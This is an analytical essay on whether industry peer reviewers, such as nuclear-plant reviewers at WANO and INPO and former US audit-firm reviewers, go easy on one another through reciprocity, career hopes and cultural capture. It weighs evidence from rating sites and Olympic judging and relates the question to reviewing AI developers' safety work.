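# Whether industry peer reviewers go easy on one another, and what that means for AI safety review

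## How industry peer review works

Industry peer review is a check of one organisation's safety or quality by people who work, or recently worked, in the same industry. Nuclear operators send engineers to examine one another's power plants, and American audit firms examined one another's work in a similar way for about twenty-five years. The case for using peers is that few people outside a specialised trade can tell good work in it from bad, but peers may go easy on the people they examine because they share careers, training and acquaintances with them. The same problem arises with the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, because few people elsewhere have the skills to review their work.

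The nuclear programmes grew out of accidents. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and adapted INPO's method. Since 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, has sent Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) to plants whose governments request them. None of these programmes replaces government inspection. In its chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026, INPO writes that the regulator inspects for compliance with federal standards, while INPO judges plants against standards of excellence that often go further.

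### A plant review, step by step

A WANO review formally begins with a request. For a new reactor, the utility's chief executive writes to the director of a WANO regional centre 18 to 24 months before the visit, under WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline for operators preparing to load fuel for the first time. Members must host reviews, however, as a condition of membership. Operating plants must have one every four years, an interval WANO adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

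The host then has a long time to prepare. At a new unit, a preparation team starts about 18 months ahead. It organises self-assessments against the standards the reviewers will use, arranges sessions in which management challenges the head of each area, and studies what reviewers found at other new units. At least a month before the visit, the plant sends the team leader a package of documents that includes the self-assessment results. This preparation fixes real weaknesses before the reviewers arrive, as intended, but it also means they see a plant that has rehearsed. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), an outside study based on WANO's documents and talks with its staff, noted that some plants assess themselves beforehand partly to reduce the number of observations made against them.

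Most of the team comes from other operators. Wahlström and his co-authors described a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each area of the plant, such as operations, maintenance or radiological protection. INPO puts the usual size at 18 to 25 people. Under the 2025 guideline, a senior member of the host plant's staff also joins the team full-time, explains how the plant works, and challenges the reviewers when he or she thinks they are wrong.

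On site, reviewers read documents and interview staff, but they spend much of their time watching people work, and they also watch a control-room crew handle events on a simulator. The team meets every day to pool its notes and agree on which problems are emerging. In the practice that Wahlström and colleagues described, the team asks "so what?" about each observation and groups those that matter under headings. Reviewers also give their observations to their counterparts, the senior managers of the areas under review, who check the facts. Later in the visit, the team writes up "areas for improvement", which in a new unit means significant gaps in readiness that could harm safety or reliability. The counterparts also have a say in the drafting.

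The team leader presents the results to the utility's chief executive and the plant's managers at an exit meeting, and a written report follows. Since Fukushima, WANO has also given each plant a confidential numerical rating that compares it with the rest of the world's industry. An operating plant gets a follow-up visit after two years. The deadline is firmer for a new unit, which should close any gap that threatens nuclear safety before its reactor first sustains a chain reaction.

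WANO has recently added continuous monitoring to these visits. It now collects about 60 performance indicators each quarter from more than 400 reactor units, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. José Gago, then WANO's incoming chairman, told NucNet that the full assessment visits would continue every four years.

### Who chooses, who pays and who reads the report

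The utilities that INPO evaluates also fund and govern it. Its budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, and its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies. Utilities also lend it employees for 18 to 24 months at a time, who make up about a third of its technical staff. INPO expected to borrow another 650 or so for short assignments in 2025. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in an interview that the utility chiefs on the board expect INPO to be demanding of their plants (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). INPO also runs WANO's Atlanta centre, so the two programmes overlap in the United States, where a plant receives WANO peer reviews and a smaller INPO visit midway between them.

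An OSART review differs from WANO and INPO reviews mainly in that a government requests it. The team also compares the plant with the IAEA's published safety standards, whereas WANO and INPO use performance objectives that the industry helped to write.

From the late 1970s until the early 2000s, American firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another under rules set by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In firm-on-firm review, the usual form, the firm under review chose another audit firm to supply the whole team. The reviewers published a clean opinion if they reported no significant weaknesses and a modified opinion if they found serious ones. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public board to inspect these firms instead.

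| Programme | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Who sees the report | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANO | WANO, from its staff and people whom other operators lend | Member operators; lent reviewers recover only their direct costs | The host's executives; other members can see results on a closed website; a regulator only if the host shares them | The host makes the corrections and WANO returns to check |
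| INPO | INPO, from permanent staff, staff on loan and short-term peers | Utilities, through dues | The utility and the industry's mutual insurer | Closer monitoring, pressure from other chief executives, an effect on insurance rates, at the extreme suspension |
| OSART | The IAEA, from experts whom countries make available | The IAEA organises the mission; countries supply the experts | The host government and operator, and often the public | Recommendations and a follow-up visit after 12 to 18 months, with no penalty |
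| Former US audit programme | Usually the firm under review | The firm under review | Anyone, through a public file | Corrective steps set by the profession, at the extreme expulsion |

INPO has the most developed response to poor results among the nuclear programmes. It scores each station from 1 to 5 and places it in one of three categories of engagement. The weakest plants receive the most attention and, if necessary, a recovery plan. If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer, receives copies of the evaluation reports and looks for problems that could affect a member's insurability. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility has not reported it, INPO promises to make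 sure the regulator is told. A bad result can cost a utility money and embarrass its chief executive in front of other chief executives, but the public sees neither the reports nor the scores.

### Improvement and assurance

Reviews serve two competing purposes. One is improvement, or helping the host run its plant better. The other is assurance, or telling outsiders such as regulators, insurers or the public that the host is safe.

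WANO designed its review process to bring about improvement, and Wahlström and colleagues recorded that it treats the station manager as the customer of a review. It therefore keeps reviews confidential, because staff will talk more freely about what goes wrong if their words stay inside the industry. The same researchers warned against using WANO reviews to persuade the public that nuclear power is safe, because this would blur the main objective and make confidentiality harder to keep. They thought OSART already had this problem, writing that its reports tend to be "quite diplomatic" because the results often become public. That was an informed impression in 2003, and they gave no count of softened findings to support it. Publication also lets outsiders notice what a report leaves out, a benefit to which they gave less weight.

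In practice, outsiders also use improvement reviews. A regulator may take some confidence from a WANO review of a new unit if the host shares the results. Insurers use INPO's evaluations, and NRC employees can observe some of them if the utility agrees. Place told Gallier that INPO's involvement in a problem area helps give the regulator confidence that the right things will happen. Once an insurer or a regulator relies on a review, a blunt one can hurt the host even if the public never reads it.

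A confidential review may help a plant a great deal and still give the public almost no evidence that the plant is safe, because the public cannot see what the reviewers found or whether the plant fixed any problems. A company that cites such a review as proof of its safety is using a tool meant for improvement to assure the public.

### Four points at which a problem can be lost

Suppose a maintenance crew signs for valve inspections it has not done. A review can fail to correct this in four ways.

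Reviewers may miss a crew's shortcut because they have only a few weeks, check only a sample of the work, and may be watching when the crew does the job properly for a visitor's benefit. More troublingly, they may see the shortcut and think nothing of it because crews at home do the same. This is a shared blind spot, a problem that both sides miss because they were trained in the same assumptions. WANO's method leaves some room for such blind spots. Reviewers work with written performance objectives, but Wahlström and colleagues observed that they also rely on their own unspoken sense of what good work looks like. The researchers suggested occasionally adding safety managers from fields such as airlines, chemicals or health care to the review teams.

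A reviewer may see a problem and not raise it, or the team may drop it before it reaches the host. Teams ask "so what?" about each observation to remove trivia, since reporting every minor fault would make the review useless. But a reviewer who wants an easy last week on site can use the same question to drop an observation that is hard to prove and certain to cause an argument.

The team may raise the problem but then reword it or grade it down. "Staff falsified inspection records" can become "documentation of inspections does not consistently meet expectations". Some rewriting is proper. The plant's managers correct errors of fact, and in WANO's process the team leader polishes blunt statements so that the host will listen. Rewording goes too far when it would make a reader think the problem is smaller than the evidence showed. Grades can understate a problem in the same way. INPO wants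 90 percent of its stations to be in the category that needs least attention by 2030, up from just under 70 percent when Place spoke to Gallier. Either better plants or gentler grading would bring INPO closer to that target, but the figure is not evidence that INPO has graded gently.

Finally, the host may fail to fix a problem that the report describes accurately. Wahlström and colleagues found that observations recur from one review to the next, and offered several explanations, including findings that were too abstract to act on and managers who had too many other tasks. WANO's staff told the researchers that they had no clear view of the best remedy.

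Reviewers soften a finding only when they keep quiet about a problem they know of or weaken its wording or grade. It is hard for outsiders to tell this from a missed problem. If a plant has an accident soon after a favourable review, the report looks the same whether the reviewers missed the cause or noticed it and kept quiet. Telling the two apart takes the reviewers' notes, an earlier draft, or testimony from someone in the room, and confidential programmes do not routinely release any of these. The remedies also differ, because a reviewer with a blind spot needs colleagues with different training, whereas one who kept quiet needs protection or a stronger reason to speak.

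### Collegial capture

The usual explanation for lenient reviews is collegial capture, in which reviewers lose their independence through the norms, careers and relationships they share with the people they review. No bribe or order is involved, so rules on gifts and payments will not catch it. Unlike a reviewer who takes a bribe, a captured reviewer may sincerely believe that his report is fair. He gives the plant he is reviewing the benefit of the doubt because he knows how difficult the job is, or because he may one day work with its staff or have them review his own plant.

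Regulatory capture is different too. It happens when a public agency that is supposed to be independent of an industry comes to serve it, perhaps because its officials hope for jobs there or depend on the companies for information. Peer reviewers openly come from inside the industry, so they can lose only their independence from the particular host and from the habits of their own trade. Working in the industry therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has been captured. A reviewer can be devoted to nuclear power and merciless towards a badly run plant because, as Place explained, a serious event at any plant makes trouble for all of them.

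Wahlström and colleagues came close to describing capture when they wrote that a team needs the integrity to resist "easy shortcuts in a willingness to please". WANO asks its reviewers both to build strong professional relationships with their counterparts at the plant and to protect the integrity of the review. These aims can conflict. A maintenance manager is more likely to show a failing pump to a reviewer he trusts, but the reviewer may then find it harder to report it.

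## The case that peers go easy on one another

Sceptics of industry peer review argue that even an honest engineer or accountant has ordinary reasons to leave a fault out of a report. He may like the people he is reviewing, fear a harsh review in return, hope for a job with the host, or want to protect the industry's reputation. He may also have learned the same mistaken habits as the host's own staff. Much of the evidence on these motives comes from online markets, sports judging and financial regulation, so applying it to peer review needs some justification.

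### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is the expectation that the reviewer's own organisation will face review in turn, by the host or by one of the host's colleagues. Its direct form is easiest to see on websites where buyers and sellers rate each other. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Ratings then appeared as soon as they were posted, so the second trader could respond to the first. When sellers rated second, the correlation between their ratings and the ones they had received was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with only 0.35 when buyers rated second. Sellers who answered a bad rating with one of their own typically did so within a day, while those who left a bad rating after the buyer had praised them took about three days.

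Buyers seem to have responded by keeping quiet. Dellarocas and Wood, whose work Bolton and colleagues cite, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 percent of eBay transactions. Yet less than 2 percent of the ratings buyers gave on the American and German sites were neutral, negative or withdrawn. The 21 percent rests on assumptions about what silent buyers thought, but the gap is large. When fear of retaliation keeps reviewers from criticizing, there is little to retaliate against, so a lack of vengeful reviews is weak evidence that reviewers feel free to speak.

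Companies that review one another rarely exchange judgments this directly. WANO draws its review teams from many operators, so a plant manager can't count on later reviewing the person who reviewed him. Sceptics reply that favours and retaliation can still be indirect. In a small industry, if a reviewer is known to be harsh, people he has never reviewed may be harsh when they review his plant.

*How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) measures such an exchange in figure skating. It compares the scores that skaters and ski jumpers received with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. In both sports the compatriot gave a higher score. In ski jumping the other judges gave slightly lower scores, which cancelled the advantage. In figure skating the other judges also gave higher scores, and skaters gained even when their compatriot sat on the panel of a different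 event. National loyalty can explain why the compatriot scored skaters higher but not why the other judges did, which Zitzewitz attributes to vote trading. Ski jumping's international federation picks the judges and tends to choose the least biased, whereas in skating the national federations pick them and tend to choose the most biased.

AI researchers met the problem in their own peer review of scientific papers in November 2025, when a software fault let someone collect the names of anonymous reviewers for more than 10,000 papers submitted to ICLR (2025), a large machine-learning conference. The organisers learned of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that third parties had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR later wrote that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. It restored all scores to what they were before the discussion began,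 so nobody can say how much the pressure would have changed the results. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* explains that organisers of another set of conferences replaced the exposed chairs of nine papers, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation, although they had no evidence that the authors had looked up the names. People who run peer review evidently take retaliation seriously, but these events do not show how often the risk of it leads reviewers to soften their findings.

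### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A reviewer from one company finds a serious fault at another. Reporting it is worth an expected $1m to his own company, because the report makes an accident at the other company less likely, and an accident would hurt every company in the industry. But there is a 30 percent chance that someone will retaliate with a harsh review that costs his company $5m. The expected cost of reporting is 0.3 × $5m, or $1.5m. Because this is more than the $1m benefit, he doesn't report the fault.

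In general, a reviewer who reasons this way reports a fault only if

*G* + *qR* > *pC*,

where *G* is his company's gain from the report, *p* is the chance of retaliation and *C* its cost. *R* is a reward for finding a fault that later proves real, and *q* is the chance that someone will confirm it. In the starting case there is no reward.

| Case | Expected gain from reporting | Expected cost of retaliation | Choice |
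|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1m | $1.5m | Silence |
| The shared loss triples | $3m | $1.5m | Report |
| Retaliation becomes impossible | $1m | $0 | Report |
| $1m reward, 80% chance of confirmation | $1.8m | $1.5m | Report |
| $1m reward, 40% chance of confirmation | $1.4m | $1.5m | Silence |

Tripling the shared loss would change the decision, since any increase above 50 percent is enough. Making retaliation impossible would also change it, however small the gain. The effect of a reward depends on the kind of fault. Anyone can check a cracked pipe, but a claim that managers discourage bad news may never be proved either way, so a bonus for confirmed faults would draw reviewers towards faults that are easy to confirm.

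The example also shows how reviewers can stay silent even when speaking up would greatly benefit their industry. Suppose 19 other companies would each gain $1m from the report too. The industry would gain $20m, at an expected cost of $1.5m to the reviewer's company. He stays silent because his company would bear the whole cost and receive only a twentieth of the benefit.

A reviewer can also retaliate without lying. Every plant has faults that a friendly reviewer might let pass, and a hostile one can report them all without breaking any rule against false findings.

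### Careers

A reviewer may also hope to get work from the host, which employs people with his skills and, if he is a consultant, may be his next client. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, argues that regulatory capture is so widespread because ordinary economic incentives drive it, and that it would be easier to fight if it depended on breaking the law. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, points to reports that people often move between financial regulators and the industry they regulate. By one newspaper's count, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010.

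Such counts show that the opportunity exists, but not that anyone softened a finding to take it. A reviewer can also impress a future employer by catching what others missed. Which motive is stronger depends on who hears about the reviewer's work and what they value. A host's chief engineer may want to hire the person who found the bad valve, while its chief executive may prefer someone who caused no trouble.

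### Identity, status and relationships

A reviewer may be lenient even without fearing reprisal or wanting a job. The fullest account of why is *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), in which the law professor James Kwak asks how American financial regulators came to favour the banks' positions before the crisis of 2007–2009. He describes a process of cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's unstated assumptions and so reach the decisions it wants, without a bribe or the hope of a job. He identifies three ways this happens, which can overlap.

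The first is identity, since people trust and favour those they see as members of their own group. Psychologists can produce this effect by sorting strangers into groups on trivial grounds. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group and were less likely to punish them. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. When a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," although they worked for the bank's existing regulator.

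People also defer to those they look up to, even when their prestige has little to do with the question at hand. As finance became more mathematical, regulators who could not follow a new risk model had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a theory backed by Nobel laureates. In peer review, an engineer from a struggling plant may hesitate to criticise the industry's most admired operator, or may assume that an odd practice there has a good reason.

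Relationships matter because people find it hard to harm someone whose good opinion they value, particularly if that person is watching. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers who worked faster when quick colleagues could watch them from behind, but only if their shifts often overlapped. A reviewer who spends weeks with his counterpart at a plant, and may meet him again at industry conferences, is in a similar position. Critics had a similar concern when they called American audit firms' reviews of one another "clubby".

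Sympathy can lead reviewers to give higher ratings even when they will never see the other person again. In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) describe how clients on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, gave freelancers increasingly high ratings between 2005 and 2014. By the end of that period, 80.7 percent of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars out of 5. Clients felt bad about giving a low rating that would lose a freelancer work. Their private feedback, which had less effect on freelancers' prospects, did not show the same rise.

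The conditions that Kwak thinks favour cultural capture of public officials fit peer reviewers at least as well. He lists close similarity between the two sides, many social ties, an industry with high status or a social purpose, and technical questions without clear answers. Industry peer review almost guarantees the first two. The nearest case in his chapter is the Minerals Management Service, which inspected American offshore oil platforms. One of its employees in Louisiana said that almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had friends there from childhood.

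The comparison is limited because a peer reviewer can be loyal to his profession and still be hard on a badly run plant. His professional identity makes him lenient only if he sees the host as one of his own, rather than as someone who has let the group down.

### Reputation and shared training

If an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them, reviewers who care about the industry's reputation have a reason to find faults. But they also have a reason to keep those faults quiet, because a published account of a badly run plant could have the same effect. A loyal reviewer might therefore describe the faults frankly in the exit meeting but tone them down in anything an outsider could read.

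The evidence here is thinner, and the best example again comes from skating. After a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union made some reforms that Zitzewitz considers sensible, but it also stopped revealing which judge gave which score and altered old score sheets on its website to hide the same information. The union's defence was that judges can break a corrupt bargain more easily when nobody can see how they voted. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz takes this seriously, since openness can help cheats check that their partners kept the bargain, but he found that the advantage of having a compatriot judge grew after the change, by about 20 percent according to his 2014 article. This is evidence about an organisation protecting itself, and individual reviewers may behave better.

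Shared training leads reviewers to miss problems rather than to understate the ones they find. Kwak quotes Baxter's warning that when regulators and those they regulate form a close-knit community, people may fail even to see a different view. Kwak gives the example of the economist Raghuram Rajan, who told a Federal Reserve conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice-chairman and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy. But Rajan was one of the world's leading finance scholars, so the example also shows that people with the standard training can spot its errors, though their colleagues may not listen.

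### From motive to effect

All this establishes that reviewers have motives to go easy, but not that they do, or that they do so often enough to matter. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his research was telling cultural capture apart from ideology, since a regulator may favour a bank simply because he believes in free markets.

Even vivid cases leave room for doubt. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, discusses emails from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of the bank Goldman Sachs. The head of the investigating team wrote of "good people who have done one bad thing", while a colleague who wanted to pursue senior executives warned against adopting Wall Street's way of thinking. Kwak thinks sympathy played a part, and that it had nothing to do with wanting a job. But he says he cannot judge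 whether the commission would have won a broader case, and he "completely" concedes that cultural capture is hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, similarly complain that much research on capture shows only that decisions coincided with industry interests.

Experiments give better evidence, and the clearest one suggests caution about the size of the effect. Airbnb, the home-rental site, randomly assigned some hosts and guests to a system that hid each side's review until both had written one or the time had run out, so neither could retaliate against a bad review. Holtz and Fradkin report that guests then wrote reviews with negative text 12 percent more often, and hosts 17 percent more often. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25 percent. The fall may have been small partly because guests became more candid but also retaliated less,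 giving 31 percent fewer one-star ratings. RentACoder, a site for freelance programmers, made a similar change in 2005. Bolton and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, while the average rating did not change significantly.

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, by one of the Airbnb researchers, adds that they could not detect any effect of hidden reviews on market outcomes, even with large samples. Fear of retaliation was therefore measurable, but removing it made little practical difference. It is uncertain how far this applies to a nuclear plant. An Airbnb guest risks one bad review from a stranger, whereas an engineer may depend on the same few hundred people for his whole career. But a guest writes alone, while a reviewer works in a team whose members would all have to agree to drop a serious fault.

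One weakness of the worked example is that it assumes reviewers calculate on behalf of their employers. An engineer on loan for three weeks will not receive the $1m or pay the $5m, and may not know either figure. He is more likely to think about an awkward final meeting, his standing with the team, or his pride in finding what others missed. Some of these concerns favour silence and others candour. The calculation fits better when the reviewing organisation signs the report and stands to lose by it, as an audit firm does.

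### What each mechanism would leave behind

If these mechanisms are at work, they should leave different traces, and different changes should remove them.

| Mechanism | What one would expect to see | What should make reports franker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Milder reports on organisations that will soon review the reviewer's own; harsh reports answered by harsh ones | One-way reviews, or verdicts sealed until both sides have reported |
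| Reciprocity through third parties | Mild reports on everyone in the pool; harsh reviewers later treated harshly by companies they never reviewed | Reviewers from outside the pool |
| Careers | Milder reports by people who later work for the host; franker ones by people about to retire | Bans on taking jobs or contracts from the host |
| Identity, status and relationships | Milder reports on friends, former colleagues and admired companies, even with no job or reprisal in prospect | Reviewers who are strangers to the host and do not belong to its profession |
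| Loyalty to the industry's reputation | Blunt private reports and mild public ones on the same visit | Publication of the original findings |
| Shared training | The fault missing from the reviewers' own notes, and missed at many companies | Reviewers with different training; rewards and secrecy should change little |

Some of these traces overlap. A mild report on a former colleague's plant could reflect friendship or the hope of a job there. Reports by reviewers close to retirement help separate the two motives, because these reviewers still have friends but no longer need an employer.

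A plant may also get a mild report because it is well run. Ruling that out requires two reviews of the same plant at about the same time, one by peers and one by people without their ties. If the outside team finds serious faults that the peers' report left out, the peers' notes would show whether they had seen those faults.

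## The case that peers are the best critics

Defenders of industry peer review accept that reviewers have reasons to keep quiet, but argue that the American nuclear industry gave its reviewers stronger reasons to speak up. They usually start with the history of INPO. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, gave the first detailed account of how the industry transformed its safety practices after Three Mile Island. Rees thought self-regulation had succeeded because the operators had come to fear one another's mistakes.

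### Hostages of each other

Before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had little to do with one another's plants. Officials told Rees that each had behaved like an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony". Jack Devanney, a blogger who argues for cheaper nuclear power, gives an example of the harm this did. About 18 months before the accident, the Davis-Besse plant had essentially the same failure. The shift supervisor went against his training, worked out what was happening and saved the reactor from damage. Nobody passed the lesson on, so the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that they only had to isolate a stuck-open safety valve.

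After the accident, utilities could see that one badly run plant might ruin them all. The public reaction stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the National Commission's report on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Plant owners also in effect insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability.

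An engineer who ignores a dangerous fault at another company's plant leaves his own company exposed to the consequences. The greater the shared loss would be, the stronger his reason to speak up.

But operators had shared this danger before 1979 too, and it had not made them inspect one another. They acted only after an accident frightened them, and such fear can fade. The oil spill commission warned that industries like this tend to become complacent after years without a disaster. The commission also thought the reputation of the whole offshore oil industry rested on its worst performers, so oil companies, too, depended on one another's safety. They lost control of wells in the Gulf 79 times between 1996 and 2009, yet they had no equivalent of INPO when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010.

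The same fear of the public's reaction gives companies a reason to be secretive. Operators are best off when a plant replaces a worn pump and nobody outside hears of it. People who live nearby still benefit from the new pump, but they learn nothing about the faults the plant has yet to fix.

### How INPO put pressure on chief executives

INPO made chief executives answer for their plants every year, whether or not there had been an accident. *Changing Business as Usual* describes the conference INPO held for them, usually in November. INPO's president took the heads of the 26 nuclear utilities into a private room and told them every site's grade, with 1 the best. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain himself on the spot, and a 5 meant problems bad enough to shut the plant. Executives with poor grades typically told the others what they were doing about them, and other companies might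 offer to lend them staff. At dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO named only the sites that had earned a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared being named to winning an Academy Award.

One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, seems to have worked similarly. It could expel companies, but research the commission cites found that pressure from other executives at industry meetings mattered more.

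The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and by 2011 none had left. INPO could also take its complaints to a plant manager's superiors, and its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania helped lead to several top executives losing their jobs.

These arrangements also reduced the risk of retaliation against individual reviewers. INPO did not let utility employees serve as peer evaluators at their own company's plants. After two weeks on site, the team spent about a week writing its report and perhaps another going through it with INPO's president. INPO issued the grade, so an angry chief executive would find it hard to blame any one company that had lent an engineer.

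Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, made large claims for its results when he testified to the oil spill commission in August 2010. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported him as saying that, during its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or to delay starting them, until they had resolved particular safety problems. He also said INPO's approach had contributed to improvements in almost every measure of safety and reliability. A typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

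INPO can't take all the credit for this. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and even Devanney, who thinks INPO was far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand catching up with an oversupply of power stations. Better plants also don't prove that reviewers wrote frank reports, because plants can improve a good deal by borrowing ideas. Ellis said that some 13,000 experts had taken part in reviews over the years and had carried better techniques home.

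Zack Pate, who ran INPO before he chaired WANO, had evidence that comparison alone can motivate plants. At the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), he said that plants in the bottom quarter on some measure worked hard to get out of it, and asked better plants for advice without prompting from WANO. WANO's combined performance index for the weakest quarter of the world's reactors rose from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. WANO ran its first trial reviews only in 1992 and 1993, so reviews cannot explain the whole rise. The plants also supplied the figures, which covered matters such as lost output and radiation exposure. Pate's evidence supports publishing figures within an industry, but it does not show whether reviewers report what a manager would rather hide.

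Embarrassing a chief executive in front of his peers also works only if INPO has graded his plant honestly, and INPO answers to a board made up mainly of the executives whose plants it grades. When the commission wrote, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent, or roughly seven to ten of the country's 66 sites, had a poor grade of 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. These grades could reflect either excellent plants or lenient grading. The applause and lower premiums also gave executives more reason to argue for a better grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

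Defenders can reply that the executives in the room had some means of checking the grades, although this check works only inside the industry. Many had employees who had served on review teams, and an engineer who had spent two weeks at a badly run site would be surprised to hear that it had earned a 1.

### Knowing where to look

Determination doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise a fault. Devanney describes INPO's inspectors as experienced plant operators who knew where the problems lay, and contrasts them with NRC inspectors who cared too much about paperwork. He says the manager of a university research reactor told him that before each NRC inspection, the manager would put an obvious but harmless error in his paperwork. The inspector would find it and write it up, the manager would apologise, and both would be satisfied. The story is second-hand, from a critic of the NRC, and the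 reactor was not part of INPO's programme. But it illustrates an advantage of peers, which is that someone who has run a reactor knows what its manager should be worried about and is harder to distract.

INPO tried to use this knowledge. It discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists. Its teams tried to be present when a reactor was starting up or shutting down, because an experienced operator might notice a hesitation that no document would record. They also examined issues that involved several departments, such as whether a plant learned from its own mistakes.

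INPO paid its permanent staff about what they could earn in the industry, which a government agency would struggle to do. The oil spill commission thought that regulators of offshore drilling needed far more expertise but would probably never have as much as the companies they regulated. If so, an industry that refuses to use its own people as reviewers may have to accept reviewers who understand less.

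Expertise helps a reviewer find a fault but does not make him report it, which weakens this argument. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, had plenty of technical experts and wrote many of the industry's safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already reach. The commission blamed the institute's lobbying role, since stricter standards would have cost its members money. Ellis stressed that INPO could not advocate for nuclear power, legally or on principle. That removes one conflict of interest, though INPO's members still pay for the reviews.

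### Confidentiality and candour

Defenders also argue that keeping a report private makes it franker. Suppose a technician knows that his crew has been signing for valve inspections it hasn't done. If the reviewers are going to publish their report, his words may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. His managers know this too and may tell staff to answer only the question asked, so he will probably say nothing. If the report stays inside the industry, he has less to fear and his managers have less reason to coach him. The reviewers hear about the missed inspections and the plant can correct the problem. Other plants can benefit too, because INPO removes the site's name and posts useful lessons on a private website.

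INPO spent nine years in court against the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to keep its reports confidential, and it won in 1993. There is some evidence from Upwork, the freelance marketplace, that people are more candid in private, since clients' public ratings of freelancers rose gradually for years while their private feedback did not. But those clients were rating someone else, whereas a technician who spoke candidly to INPO's reviewers would be informing on his own crew.

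He may also be more afraid of his manager than of the newspapers. INPO's kind of confidentiality does little to ease that fear, because the report goes to the site's managers and the utility's chief executive. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, the rig's owner, Transocean, commissioned a survey of its safety culture. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Workers with this fear need a reviewer who will keep their names from their employer, which a reviewer can promise whether or not he publishes his report.

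The Transocean survey also illustrates that frank answers from staff do not guarantee an alarming report, even when one would be justified. Crew members described a climate of fear, yet the reviewers still found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". The reviewers may have been right about those aspects.

Another drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders can't tell a frank report from a bland one if they can't read either. INPO did not cooperate with Rees, so he had to get its documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility subject to freedom-of-information law. To judge whether INPO is tough on its members, outsiders must rely largely on what INPO and its members say. The NRC is better placed to judge, because INPO meets with it four times a year to discuss trends and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

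As a compromise, INPO could publish its verdicts but not what staff had told it. In 1985, a panel of industry leaders commissioned by the utilities proposed that INPO name the plants it judged excellent and those that needed special attention. The industry rejected only this one of the panel's recommendations. In 1992, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, similarly recommended naming plants that persistently did badly.

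Naming a plant would not expose anything a technician had said, so the simplest candour argument does not rule it out. A better objection is that managers who expected a bad grade to reach the newspapers might well coach their staff more carefully and fight harder over every finding. But publication would also make it harder for INPO to give a bad plant a good grade, since an accident there would embarrass INPO too. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because the industry never tried publishing grades.

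### The conditions INPO enjoyed

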